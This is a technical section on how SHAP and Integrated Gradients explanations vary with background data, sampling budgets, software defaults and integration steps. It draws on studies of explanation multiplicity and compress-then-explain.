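### Explanation multiplicity

Hwang and colleagues used four datasets to measure the stability of explanations for individual predictions. They use the term "explanation multiplicity" for cases where the same method gives several substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Rows | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Good or bad credit risk | 988 | 16 |
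| Diabetes | Onset of diabetes | 392 | 8 |
| ACS Income | Income above $50,000 | 45,960 | 8 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Serious delinquency within two years | 45,000 | 10 |

On each dataset they trained decision trees, random forests, XGBoost (an ensemble of trees trained one after another) and two kinds of neural network, a simple multilayer perceptron and FT-Transformer, which adapts the transformer architecture to tables. They explained the predictions with KernelSHAP and Permutation SHAP, an estimator that uses feature orders. In the main comparisons they used a background of 100 rows, which they chose by simple random sampling, by k-means, by a compression method called "compress then explain", or by sorting the training data by predicted probability and drawing 20 rows at random from each fifth.

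To compare sources of variation, they used what they call a dual-seed protocol. A seed is a number that sets the starting point of a program's random draws. One seed controlled the training of the model and another controlled the selection of background rows, and they changed one while holding the other fixed. With five background seeds, each test case received five explanations, which gave ten pairs to compare. On the two small datasets, retraining the model changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did, with some exceptions. Redrawing the background had the larger effect on the two large datasets.

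They measured the disagreement within each pair in several ways. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the attributions. The top-three Jaccard distance compares the sets of the three features with the largest absolute attributions, and is 0 if the sets are the same, 0.5 if one feature differs and 1 if all three differ. Rank-biased overlap compares the whole rankings but gives more weight to the top.

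A distance of 0.1 means little on its own, so they also calculated how far apart randomly generated explanations would be. For the Euclidean distance, they distributed a total attribution of $T=0.4$ at random among the $d$ features according to a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for splitting a fixed total into random shares. The root-mean-square distance between two such explanations is

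$$\sqrt{\frac{2T^2}{\kappa+1}\left(1-\frac{\rho^2}{m}-\frac{(1-\rho)^2}{d-m}\right)}$$

where $\rho$ is the average share of the total that goes to the $m$ leading features, and a larger $\kappa$ means less random variation. For rankings, they used the Mallows model, which starts from a common order and makes a ranking less likely the more pairs of features it reverses. They tried a range of settings for each model and took the smallest resulting reference distance as the threshold. They then reported how many pairs of real explanations exceeded it.

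The explanations looked stable by Euclidean distance. With 100 background rows, the share of pairs above the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. But the rankings looked unstable. For FT-Transformer with KernelSHAP and random sampling, the top-three distance exceeded its threshold in 24% of pairs on ACS Income, 28% on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes and 49% on Give Me Some Credit.

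Part of this contrast comes from the thresholds. With ten features, the smallest Euclidean reference distance in their range of settings is about 0.125. If the absolute attributions in each of two explanations sum to less than 0.06, the distance between the explanations cannot reach that threshold, even if the ranking is completely reversed. Such small totals are plausible on Give Me Some Credit, where only 6.7% of borrowers become seriously delinquent and most predictions should lie near the average. The threshold for the top three features, however, is below 0.5, so replacing one feature exceeds it. The 49% is therefore the share of pairs with different top-three sets.

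Comparing the leading features requires no threshold. The table gives the results for FT-Transformer and KernelSHAP, with "compress then explain" abbreviated to CTE.

| Dataset | Pairs of runs with different leading features: random | The same: CTE | Cases where the five runs did not all agree: random | The same: CTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 4.9% | 8.1% | 10.1% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 7.3% | 11.4% | 15.2% |
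| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 32.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |

If two analysts each used their own 100 random background rows to explain the same prediction on Give Me Some Credit, they would thus name different main reasons in 42.9% of cases. On the two small datasets, they would nearly always name the same one. Rankings were not reliably more stable for confident predictions. On Give Me Some Credit, rankings for predictions above 0.9 or below 0.1 sometimes varied more than those for predictions near 0.5.

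The German Credit applicant from the start of the report is an extreme case. The model gave this applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, the attribution for existing credit lines ranged from 0.004 to 0.084 and its rank from second to eleventh. No feature ranked in the top three in more than three runs. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features ranked in the top three in at least four runs.

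Hwang and colleagues warn against attributing all of this variation to the choice of background rows. The seed meant to fix KernelSHAP's random coalitions had no effect when the software sampled only some of them, so both the background rows and the coalitions could vary between runs. This affects German Credit, where the budget of 1,024 covered less than 2% of the 65,536 coalitions. When they removed background sampling for that dataset by using all 790 training rows, the top three still changed in about 9–13% of pairs for the neural networks under most sampling methods.

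But Give Me Some Credit has ten features, which form 1,024 coalitions, so KernelSHAP did not need to sample them. The 42.9% should therefore come almost entirely from the choice of background rows. The Diabetes results support this. KernelSHAP could also enumerate every coalition of that dataset's eight features, and the disagreement rounded to zero once the background contained all 313 training rows.

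On Give Me Some Credit, using 1,600 random rows instead of 100 also reduced the share of pairs with different top-three sets, from 49% to 19%. The larger sample cuts the standard error to a quarter, but the computation takes about 16 times as long.

### Compress then explain

Random samples are inefficient because they often contain too many rows of one kind and too few of another. Baniecki and colleagues propose choosing rows that represent the full data better than a random sample of the same size, then running an ordinary explainer with those rows as the background. They call this procedure "compress then explain".

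The compression relies on kernel thinning, which Dwivedi and Mackey (2021), in *Kernel Thinning*, developed for reducing large samples. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two rows are, and it also defines a class of functions on the data. Kernel thinning looks for a small set of rows on which all these functions have nearly the same averages as on the full data. The largest remaining difference is the maximum mean discrepancy:

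$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{\lVert h\rVert\le1}\big|\mathbb{E}_P[h(X)]-\mathbb{E}_Q[h(X)]\big|$$

Here $P$ is the full data, $Q$ is the small set, and $h$ ranges over the functions in the class with norm at most 1. The algorithm splits the rows into subsets of comparable quality by assigning each row at random, with probabilities that keep the subsets balanced. It then picks the best subset and refines it.

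Kernel thinning compares every row with every other, so its running time grows with the square of the number of rows. Shetty, Dwivedi and Mackey (2021), in *Distribution Compression in Near-linear Time*, made it practical for large datasets with an algorithm called Compress++. With the setting that Baniecki and colleagues use in their code, it would reduce 16,384 rows to 128 as follows:

1. Divide the rows into 64 groups of 256.
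2. Join the groups in fours, and use kernel thinning to keep half of each set of 1,024. This leaves 16 groups of 512.
3. Join these in fours and halve them again, which leaves four groups of 1,024.
4. Join the four groups and halve them once more, which leaves 2,048 rows.
5. Apply a slower and more accurate round of thinning to these rows to select the final 128.

The procedure works mostly on small groups, which saves time, and the random errors of the separate halvings partly cancel. Shetty and colleagues prove that it increases the error by at most a factor of 4. In their tests, thinning 65,000 points with ten features took 1.5 minutes instead of 20. Baniecki and colleagues compressed about 20,000 rows to 128 in less than a second, which is negligible compared with the time needed to compute the explanations.

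In theory, thinning is much more accurate than random sampling. Dwivedi and Mackey show that, for suitable data, $\sqrt{n}$ thinned rows have a discrepancy of order $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, while a random sample of the same size has one of order $n^{-1/4}$. For a background of $K=\sqrt{n}$ rows, the error therefore shrinks roughly as $1/K$ instead of $1/\sqrt{K}$.

Baniecki and colleagues connect this discrepancy to explanations. Let $v$ be the value function with the full data as the background, $\tilde v$ the one with the compressed rows, and $C$ a bound on the absolute size of the model's output. They prove that for every coalition

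$$|v(S)-\tilde v(S)|\le C\cdot\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}$$

where the hat marks an estimate of the discrepancy based on smoothed versions of the two sets of rows. Since an attribution is a weighted average of differences between two coalition values, and the weights sum to 1, its error is at most $2C\cdot\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}$. The proof also needs a feature space with a volume of at most 1, as when every feature lies between 0 and 1. The result is a worst-case bound. It explains why a smaller discrepancy should help, but it is no substitute for measuring the error.

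For those measurements, they used neural networks from OpenXAI, a collection of benchmarks for explanation methods, and compared each explanation with one based on a much larger background. They repeated every selection of rows 33 times. On Give Me Some Credit, compression reduced KernelSHAP's mean absolute error by 39% and halved the spread of that error between repetitions. The error reductions on three other datasets were between 38% and 40%. By the square-root rule, a random sample needs about 2.7 times as many rows to reduce its error by 39%, which agrees with their finding that compression achieves the same accuracy with between a third and half as many rows. This saving is useful, but much smaller than the theoretical rates might suggest.

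Hwang and colleagues used the same method on a version of the same dataset, and the leading feature still differed in 32.0% of pairs, compared with 42.9% under random sampling. The two findings are compatible. A method can remove over a third of the error and leave most of the changes in rank, because the order of two features also depends on the gap between their attributions. For example, suppose the gap between the two leading features is half the standard error of their difference, and the errors are normally distributed. Each run then has a 31% chance of ranking them the wrong way round, and two runs disagree 43% of the time. If the error shrinks by 39%, the chance of a wrong order falls to 21%, and two runs still disagree 33% of the time. These figures are close to the measured ones partly by luck, since the gaps vary between borrowers and more than two features could rank first.

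Compression did not improve the results for the leading feature on the two small datasets. The difference on Diabetes, 7.3% against 5.9%, is about 11 of 790 comparisons, too few to show that compression made the results worse.

### Why k-means summaries can be stable and wrong

K-means appears to remedy this instability. The cluster centres depend on every training row, so different runs tend to find similar centres. Hwang and colleagues found much less variation between runs with k-means than with the other methods.

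The prediction at a cluster's centre generally differs from the average prediction in the cluster, as with the mean reference in the product example. This error comes only from the spread within the cluster. For a linear model, the centres give exact attributions if each is weighted by its cluster's size, because only the mean of each feature matters. The more strongly a model's output curves or its features interact, the more the attributions can differ from those computed with the full data.

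The software also rounds each coordinate of a centre to the nearest value that occurs in the data, so the centre may be a combination of values that no real borrower has. KernelSHAP weights the centres by cluster size, while Permutation SHAP weights them equally. The same summary therefore gives the two explainers different backgrounds, and their target attributions can differ even without sampling error.

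Hwang and colleagues compared explanations based on 100 rows with explanations based on the full training set. On Give Me Some Credit, the average Euclidean distance between the two was 0.026–0.051 for k-means, depending on the model, and 0.006–0.010 for random samples. The decision tree gives the clearest comparison because some of the neural networks' predictions differed between the sampled and full-background runs. For the tree, the top three features differed from those of the full background in 89% of comparisons for k-means, 16% for compress then explain and 6% for random sampling.

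Random sampling did better here than compression, possibly because a tree's output changes in sudden jumps, while kernel thinning with the usual Gaussian kernel is designed to preserve the averages of smooth functions. But compression cannot have a general weakness with trees, since Baniecki and colleagues found that it also improved SHAP explanations for XGBoost models.

For an analyst who wants the full training data as the background, this shift is a systematic error, so averaging several k-means runs removes little of it. It also may not cancel when two backgrounds are compared. If the full set of applicants varies more than the accepted applicants do, 100 centres will usually leave more spread within the clusters of the full set, and the two summaries will have different errors. Rerunning k-means cannot reveal this, but an analyst can detect it by comparing each summary's attributions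 with those from a large random sample of the same population.

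## Feature-subset sampling, computing budgets and software defaults

An explanation can change from run to run even when the background rows stay the same, because most estimators evaluate only a sample of the coalitions. The size of the resulting sampling error depends on the estimator, the number of model evaluations allowed, and software settings the analyst may never have checked. It can also depend on the background.

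### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling averages a feature's effect over a few random orders of joining instead of all of them. For each order, it works as follows:

1. Start from the empty coalition, in which every feature has its background values, and record the average prediction over the background rows.
2. Switch the first feature in the order to its actual value, run the model on all the rows again, and credit the change in the average prediction to that feature.
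3. Switch the other features one at a time in the same way, until every feature has its actual value.

A feature's estimated attribution is its average credit over the sampled orders. The credits in each order add up to the prediction minus the reference prediction, so completeness holds no matter how few orders are sampled. With the background rows fixed, the choice of orders is the only source of randomness.

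The PermutationExplainer in SHAP goes through each order forwards and then in reverse. These two passes give exact attributions if features interact only in pairs. An interaction between two features goes entirely to the one that joins later, so averaging the two passes gives each feature half. For the product model $x_1x_2$ at the input (2, 2) with the baseline (1, 0), $x_1$ receives 0 and $x_2$ receives 4 if $x_1$ joins first. In reverse, each receives 2. The averages are 1 and 3, which match the exact values found earlier.

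One pair of orders is not enough to attribute an interaction among three features correctly. The last feature to join receives the whole interaction, so a forward and a reverse pass split it between the first and last features and give nothing to the middle one. Each should receive a third, which requires averaging over many orders.

### KernelSHAP's weighted regression

KernelSHAP uses the fact that the Shapley values also solve a regression problem. The regression approximates the value of each coalition by adding up one coefficient $\beta_i$ per member:

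$$\min_{\beta}\sum_{S\neq\emptyset,D}\omega(S)\Big(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i\Big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{d}\beta_i=v(D)-v(\emptyset)$$

$$\omega(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

If the sum runs over all coalitions, the best coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In the product example, the two single-member coalitions have values 0 and 2 and equal weights, and the coefficients must add up to 4. Minimising $\beta_1^2+(2-\beta_2)^2$ under that constraint again gives 1 and 3.

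The weights $\omega$ favour very small and very large coalitions. With 16 features, the 32 coalitions that have one or 15 members carry 32% of the total weight, while the 12,870 coalitions with eight members carry 4% between them. The SHAP software spends its budget accordingly:

1. It evaluates the empty and the full coalition, which determine the constraint.
2. It evaluates every coalition with one member or with all but one, then every coalition with two members or all but two, and so on while the budget is large enough to cover a whole size.
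3. It draws coalitions of the remaining sizes at random, usually together with their complements.
4. It solves the regression for the coalitions it has evaluated.

Norsk Regnesentral, a Norwegian research institute that maintains a similar package, calls this approach "semi-deterministic". With 16 features and a budget of 1,024, the second step covers 272 coalitions, which account for 49% of the weight, and leaves 752 to be sampled at random. If the budget covers every coalition, no random sampling is needed.

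Two baselines can produce different errors with the same model, input, algorithm and number of evaluations. KernelSHAP is exact for a value function that is a sum of feature effects once it has evaluated enough different coalitions. Its error comes from interactions, and their size depends on the background. In the product model, the interaction between the two features is 4 against the baseline (0, 0) but 2 against (1, 0). Permutation sampling with single orders is affected in the same way. The credit of $x_1$ is 0 or 4 against the first baseline and 0 or 2 against the second, so its standard error is twice as large for the first.

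### Variance from references and from feature orders

When the references are themselves a random sample, the two kinds of sampling error combine. Suppose the software draws $K$ independent references and gives each of them $m$ independent feature orders of its own. Let $\Delta(r,O)$ be the credit that feature $i$ receives in order $O$ against the single reference $r$. Its average over all orders is $\phi_i(r)$, the exact attribution against that reference. Two variances matter:

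$$\sigma_R^2=\mathrm{Var}\big(\phi_i(R)\big),\qquad \sigma_O^2=\mathbb{E}_R\big[\mathrm{Var}_O\big(\Delta(R,O)\mid R\big)\big]$$

The first is the variance across references from the previous section, written $\sigma_i^2$ there. The second measures how much the credits differ between orders for a typical reference. For one reference, the average of $m$ credits has expected value $\phi_i(R)$ and, on average over references, a conditional variance of $\sigma_O^2/m$. By the law of total variance, its overall variance is $\sigma_R^2+\sigma_O^2/m$. The estimate averages $K$ independent terms of this kind, so

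$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{\sigma_R^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_O^2}{Km}$$

Sampling more feature orders per reference reduces only the second term of the variance, while sampling more references reduces both terms. For a fixed total of $Km$ passes through the features, the variance is therefore smallest with as many references as possible and one order for each. With a single baseline, the first term is zero because no references are sampled.

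The formula changes if all references share the same $m$ orders. An order that happens to favour feature $i$ then does so against every reference at once, and averaging over references cannot remove the effect. Let $\sigma_C^2=\mathrm{Var}_O(\mathbb{E}_R[\Delta(R,O)])$ be the part of $\sigma_O^2$ that is common to all references. The variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{\sigma_R^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_C^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_O^2-\sigma_C^2}{Km}$$

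The middle term does not depend on $K$. With the applicant population as the background, the attribution of "male" in the hiring model has $\sigma_R^2 = 0.0225$, $\sigma_O^2 = 0.025$ and $\sigma_C^2 = 0.0025$. The table shows four ways to use 1,000 single passes.

| References | Orders | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 separate orders for each | 0.016 |
| 100 | 10 orders shared by all | 0.022 |
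| 1,000 | 1 separate order for each | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 1 order shared by all | 0.050 |

The target is only 0.05, so the last design is useless despite having the most references. (Forward and reverse passes would remove the error from the orders completely here, because the model has only two features.)

SHAP's PermutationExplainer and KernelExplainer both evaluate each sampled coalition on all the background rows, so the rows share the same sampled orders or coalitions. A larger background therefore doesn't remove the part of the sampling error that the rows have in common. This fits the German Credit result of Hwang and colleagues, in which explanations still changed between runs with all 790 training rows as the background. When two backgrounds are compared using the same orders, however, errors common to both can cancel in the difference between their explanations.

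### Equal settings, equal cost and equal accuracy

Comparing two backgrounds "with the same implementation" could mean three different things. Suppose the model has 16 features, one background has 100 rows, and the other is a single baseline. Each coalition requires 100 model evaluations with the first background and one with the second.

| Standard | 100-row background | Single baseline | Question it answers |
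|---|---|---|---|
| Equal settings | 1,000 coalitions, 100,000 evaluations | 1,000 coalitions, 1,000 evaluations | What happens if a user changes only the background? |
| Equal cost | 1,000 coalitions, 100,000 evaluations | Up to 100,000 coalitions, enough for all 65,536 | Which attributions are closer to their own targets for the same computing effort? |
| Equal accuracy | As many as the tolerance requires | As many as the tolerance requires | Do the targets differ, and how much does each cost to estimate? |

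Equal settings tend to favour the larger background because it receives 100 times as much computation and because averaging over rows smooths out some of the variation between coalitions. In the hiring model, the variance between orders is 0.0025 with the whole population as the background but 0.025 with an average member as the baseline. The standard still makes sense for someone who wants to know what will happen when a team changes one argument in its code. Hentschel holds the number of background rows constant when comparing ways to choose them. Two backgrounds with the same number of rows need the same amount of computation at the same settings, so the first two standards then coincide.

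With 100,000 evaluations each and 16 features, the single baseline can use every coalition and has no sampling error, while the 100-row background can use only about 1.5% of them. This computational advantage matters to a lender that has to explain each decision within a fixed time, but it is no reason to think that the baseline is the right comparison for a refused applicant. The background's result also depends on how the evaluations are divided between rows and coalitions. They could instead cover 1,000 rows and 100 coalitions, and an unfavourable split can make a background look worse than necessary.

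Equal accuracy is the best of the three standards for testing whether the backgrounds themselves give different attributions, because neither side's results are noisier. Computing effort is then measured instead of fixed in advance. Baniecki and colleagues used this standard when they counted how many background rows compression saves.

The number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy depends on the estimator as well as the background. In the hiring model, suppose an analyst wants a standard error of 0.01 for the attribution of "male". With single random orders, a baseline of a woman who does not lift well takes 2,500 orders, or 7,500 evaluations, while the applicant population takes 475 references with one order each, or 1,425 evaluations. With forward and reverse passes, the baseline takes fewer evaluations than the population. It gives the exact attribution after four evaluations,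 while the population takes 225 references, or 900 evaluations.

Software can enforce a tolerance automatically. The R function *permshap* calculates exact values for up to eight features. For more features, it keeps sampling until the results are "sufficiently precise" and reports standard errors. These standard errors apply only to the selected background rows (200 by default) and do not include the error from choosing those rows. Covert and Lee's proposed stopping rule for KernelSHAP uses a relative tolerance, comparing the largest standard error with the range of the attributions. Sampling may therefore stop with larger absolute errors for a background that spreads the attributions more widely. An analyst who wants equal accuracy should set the same absolute tolerance for both backgrounds.

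### What recent estimators achieve at a given budget

A better estimator makes equal accuracy cheaper. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, combine regression with random sampling. They train a simple model $g$ to predict the value of a coalition from its members, and use the identity

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(g)+\phi_i(v-g)$$

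which holds because Shapley values are linear in the value function. If $g$ is a linear model or a set of decision trees, a computer can calculate $\phi_i(g)$ exactly. Sampling is then necessary only for the remainder $v-g$, which is small if $g$ fits well.

The standard version divides the sampled coalitions into ten parts. It trains $g$ on nine of them, estimates the correction $\phi_i(v-g)$ from the tenth, repeats this for each part and averages the results. The estimate is unbiased because each correction uses only coalitions that its $g$ was not trained on. This is useful for comparing two backgrounds, because neither background's estimate has a systematic error.

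Witter and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets with a budget of 40 coalitions per feature. They measured the error as the squared distance between the estimated and exact attributions, divided by the squared size of the exact attributions. In the table, MSR ("maximum sample reuse") marks their own methods. Leverage SHAP is an earlier refinement of KernelSHAP that chooses coalitions according to their influence on the regression.

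| Estimator | Mean relative squared error | Its square root |
|---|---|---|
| Tree MSR | 0.00014 | 1.2% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Linear MSR | 0.00054 | 2.3% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Permutation SHAP | 0.00148 | 3.8% |

Tree MSR's advantage varies widely across datasets. On Real Estate, its error is only 15% below KernelSHAP's, and both errors are negligible. On NHANES, a health dataset, KernelSHAP's error is about 390 times as large as Tree MSR's. For datasets with 30 or more features, the explained models were random forests, which a tree-based $g$ may approximate unusually well. This cannot fully explain the advantage, because Tree MSR also reduced the error by a factor of 90 for a neural network trained on Adult, a census dataset.

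These results are based on the number of value-function evaluations, not computing time. A faster version of Tree MSR trains and corrects $g$ on the same coalitions. It runs 2.6 to 9.9 times as fast, but its error is typically 1.8 times as large and its estimates are biased towards the attributions of $g$. If $g$ fits one background's value function better than the other's, this bias may not cancel when the two backgrounds are compared.

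All the errors in the table are for a single baseline, where each coalition takes one model evaluation. With 100,000 evaluations and 16 features, a 100-row background allows about 62 coalitions per feature, more than in the test, while a 1,000-row background allows only six. Witter and colleagues found Tree MSR less accurate than KernelSHAP at very small budgets. They also found that Proxy SPEX, a related method that keeps only the most influential terms of its fitted trees, is more accurate than KernelSHAP up to about five coalitions per feature but less accurate at larger budgets. For a fixed number of model evaluations, the best estimator can therefore depend on the number of background rows. None of these methods reduces the error from sampling the background rows.

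### Defaults in the SHAP software

Most analysts leave many of the SHAP package's settings unchanged, and several defaults can affect two backgrounds differently. The newest version listed in SHAP's *Release notes* is 0.52.0, from 28 May 2026.

One default limits the size of the background. Some explainers, including PermutationExplainer, pass the background table to a masker, which fills in the absent features. According to the SHAP documentation, the standard masker has the setting `max_samples=100`. If the table has more than 100 rows, the software draws 100 and ignores the rest. The SHAP masker for grouped features has the same limit. An analyst who compares a background of 80 accepted applicants with a background of all 30,000 applicants would therefore use all of the first and 0.3% of the second.

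Repeating the calculation does not reveal the sampling error from the background, because the SHAP function that draws the rows uses the same random seed by default. Every run therefore uses the same 100 rows, and the background adds no variation between runs. The sampling error is still as large as for any other random 100 rows. The selection can also differ between package versions even with a fixed seed, because version 0.42 switched from sampling with replacement to sampling without replacement.

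In a discussion on GitHub, a user complained that the software reduces the background "no matter what you do". An analyst can prevent this by creating the masker explicitly with a higher limit. Since version 0.52.0, the software logs a message when it draws a subsample, but only at the INFO level, which Python hides by default. KernelExplainer, by contrast, uses every row it receives and only warns about the running time. Given the same table of 30,000 rows, KernelExplainer uses all of them and PermutationExplainer uses 100.

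KernelExplainer's default feature selection can also change the attributions. Before the final regression, KernelExplainer can select features with a lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero. The `l1_reg` setting controls this selection, and according to the SHAP documentation, version 0.47.0 changed its default from "auto" to "num_features(10)". The old default selected features only if the software had evaluated less than 20% of the possible coalitions. The new default always keeps ten features and gives the rest an attribution of exactly zero.

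The change affects any model with more than ten features. With 11 features, the default budget covers all 2,046 coalitions except the empty and full ones, so KernelSHAP could return exact values, but the selection still removes a feature. With the old default and the same budget, selection began only at 14 features. The remaining attributions also change, because they must still add up to the full difference between the prediction and the reference prediction. Suppose a model adds up 12 features that each raise the prediction by 1. If the lasso keeps ten, those ten receive 1.2 each and the other two receive 0.

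This error is systematic, and it can differ between backgrounds because the lasso may select different features for each. A feature could then have an attribution of zero against all applicants and a clear contribution against accepted ones, although its two targets are almost the same. The release notes for version 0.47.0, from March 2025, do not list the change, although a warning shown in a Contextual AI tutorial had announced it for version 0.29. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, a guide to another package built on SHAP, explains that setting `l1_reg` to 0 or False turns the selection off.

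Budget settings are hard to compare because they count different things. The SHAP documentation describes KernelExplainer's `nsamples` as the number of times the model is re-evaluated. Seldon describes it more accurately as the number of feature subsets, each evaluated on all background rows. In PermutationExplainer's `shap_values` function, the budget is the number of complete cycles, each with a forward and a reverse pass. The table gives the defaults for 16 features and 100 background rows.

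| | KernelExplainer | PermutationExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting | `nsamples` = 2 × 16 + 2,048 = 2,080 | `npermutations` = 10 |
| What it counts | Coalitions | Forward-and-reverse cycles |
| Coalition evaluations | 2,080 | 10 × 2 × (16 + 1) = 340 |
| Model evaluations | 208,000 | 34,000 |

If an analyst used the first explainer for one background and the second for another, the first would receive six times the computation. Giving both explainers the same budget does not make them equivalent either. Hwang and colleagues set both KernelSHAP's `nsamples` and Permutation SHAP's `max_evals` to 256 for datasets with eight features. With that budget, KernelSHAP can evaluate every coalition once and be exact, while Permutation SHAP evaluates some coalitions repeatedly and covers only about 15 of the 20,160 possible pairs of orders. The same call can also do a different amount of computation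 in versions before 0.52.0, which corrected how `shap_values` converts cycles into `max_evals`.

The general `Explainer` interface's default setting, "auto", chooses an estimator based on the model and the masker, so supplying the background in a different form may also change the estimator. Naming the algorithm explicitly avoids this. Results from different packages need the same caution because their defaults differ. By default, the R function *kernelshap* is exact for up to eight features and combines exact calculation with sampling for more, while the Python version's default budget covers all coalitions of 11 features.

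The same explainer with the same settings can use different amounts of computation for two backgrounds. PermutationExplainer skips model evaluations when a feature has the same value in the background as in the input. This is common in data with many zeros, so a baseline of zeros may need much less computation than one would expect from the settings. To compare backgrounds using equal computation, an analyst should count the rows that the model processes, for instance by wrapping the prediction function in a counter.

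## Baselines and numerical integration in Integrated Gradients

The main error in Integrated Gradients is systematic. It comes from replacing an integral with a finite sum, and its size depends on the baseline. The method evaluates no coalitions, and with a single baseline it usually makes no random draws.

### The integral and the sum

For a model $f$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of feature $i$ as

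$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ is the position on the straight line from the baseline, where it is 0, to the input, where it is 1. The partial derivative measures how fast the output changes with feature $i$ at that position, and the factor in front is the feature's total change from baseline to input. Multiplying each partial derivative by its feature's change and summing over features gives the slope of the output along the line. The integral of this slope is the total change in output, $f(x)-f(x')$, which is why completeness holds.

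For most neural networks nobody can solve the integral exactly, so the software divides the line into $m$ equal steps. Sundararajan and colleagues take the gradient at the end of each step that lies nearer the input:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(x'+\frac{k}{m}(x-x')\Big)$$

This is a right-endpoint sum, and it takes $m$ gradient evaluations. With one step and a zero baseline, it reduces to each feature's value times its gradient at the input. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) therefore treats explanations that multiply inputs by gradients as Integrated Gradients with a single step.

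One integration step is usually far too few. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) compared input times gradient, a one-step approximation, with the full numerical calculation for three image classifiers. The attributions differed by 79% to 98% on average.

### Equal steps with unequal errors

The product model $f=x_1x_2$ at the input (2, 2) shows how the error depends on the baseline.

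| | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for $x_1$ along the line | $2\alpha$ | $2\alpha$ |
| Gradient for $x_2$ along the line | $2\alpha$ | $1+\alpha$ |
| Exact attributions | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| Right-endpoint sum for $x_1$ | $2+2/m$ | $1+1/m$ |
| Right-endpoint sum for $x_2$ | $2+2/m$ | $3+1/m$ |
| Excess over the correct total of 4 | $4/m$ | $2/m$ |

The exact attributions equal the Shapley values for this model, but the sums miss them by twice as much from the baseline (0, 0) as from (1, 0). The gradients rise along both lines, and each step is evaluated at its right end, where the gradient is highest, so the sums are always too large. For a smooth model, the excess is approximately the change in the output's slope between baseline and input, divided by $2m$. The slope rises from 0 to 8 on the first line and from 2 to 6 on the second.

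With 50 steps, the attribution to $x_1$ is 2.04 with the first baseline and 1.02 with the second. The difference is 1.02, although the targets differ by exactly 1.

The midpoint rule takes the gradient halfway through each step instead. It is exact for both baselines, even with a single step, because these gradients change at a constant rate, so the gradient at the midpoint equals the average over the step. Gradients in real networks are less regular, so the midpoint rule has errors too, but for smooth functions they shrink with the square of the number of steps. Two analysts who both report "50 steps" may have very different errors if they use different rules.

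In some networks, Integrated Gradients needs no approximation with a zero baseline but does with others. Hesse and colleagues study networks without bias terms, the constants that each layer normally adds. With common activation functions such as ReLU, multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to the input, so evaluating it once gives the exact attributions. Removing the bias terms from three image classifiers lowered their top-five accuracy, the share of images for which the right label was among the top five predictions, by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

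The model that outputs the smaller of two numbers has the same property. At the input (1, 3), a single gradient at the input gives the exact attributions from the baseline (0, 0), which are 1 and 0. From the baseline (2, 0), the exact attributions are −0.5 and 1.5, because the second number is smaller along the first half of the line from baseline to input and the first number is smaller along the other half, but a single gradient at the input gives −1 and 0. An analyst who used one gradient for both baselines would be comparing a correct explanation with a badly wrong one.

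### What the completeness check can miss

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that completeness roughly holds, and to use more steps if it doesn't. A discrepancy is evidence of integration error because Integrated Gradients, unlike KernelSHAP, does not force the attributions to have the right sum.

A correct sum is much weaker evidence, because errors in separate features can cancel. Take the model $f=x_1^2+4x_2-x_2^2$ at the input (2, 2) with the baseline (0, 0). The exact attributions are 4 and 4. The gradient for $x_1$ rises from 0 to 4 along the line while the gradient for $x_2$ falls from 4 to 0, so the right-endpoint sums are

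$$\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_1=4+\frac{4}{m},\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_2=4-\frac{4}{m}$$

The attributions sum to 8, the correct total, for any number of steps, so checking the sum does not reveal the integration error. With one step the attributions are 8 and 0, and with 20 steps each is still off by 5%.

As with the stopping rule for KernelSHAP, a relative tolerance can allow more error for one baseline than for another. Analysts usually divide the discrepancy by the difference in predictions, which in the climate example was 15.4°C for the map of zeros but −0.3°C for the year 2025. A tolerance of 5% would allow a discrepancy of only 0.015°C for the year 2025 but 0.77°C for the map of zeros, which is larger than the entire 0.3°C difference for 2025.

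A better test is to double the number of steps $m$ and compare the attributions feature by feature. The error of a right-endpoint sum is roughly proportional to $1/m$, so doubling $m$ changes each attribution by about as much as the error that remains. In the product model with the baseline (0, 0), going from 50 to 100 steps lowers the attribution of $x_1$ from 2.04 to 2.02, and the remaining error is also 0.02.

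Hesse and colleagues made a similar comparison for AlexNet, an image classifier. They measured the average absolute difference between the attributions at various step counts and those at 300 steps, and found that the attributions settled after about 128 steps. Because the differences are absolute, errors in different features cannot cancel out. However, the result is an average for one network, and an analyst using a different baseline would have to repeat the test.

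### How many steps are enough

Sundararajan and colleagues originally advised that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. In the product model, a right-endpoint sum comes within 5% after 20 steps from the baseline (0, 0) and after 10 from (1, 0).

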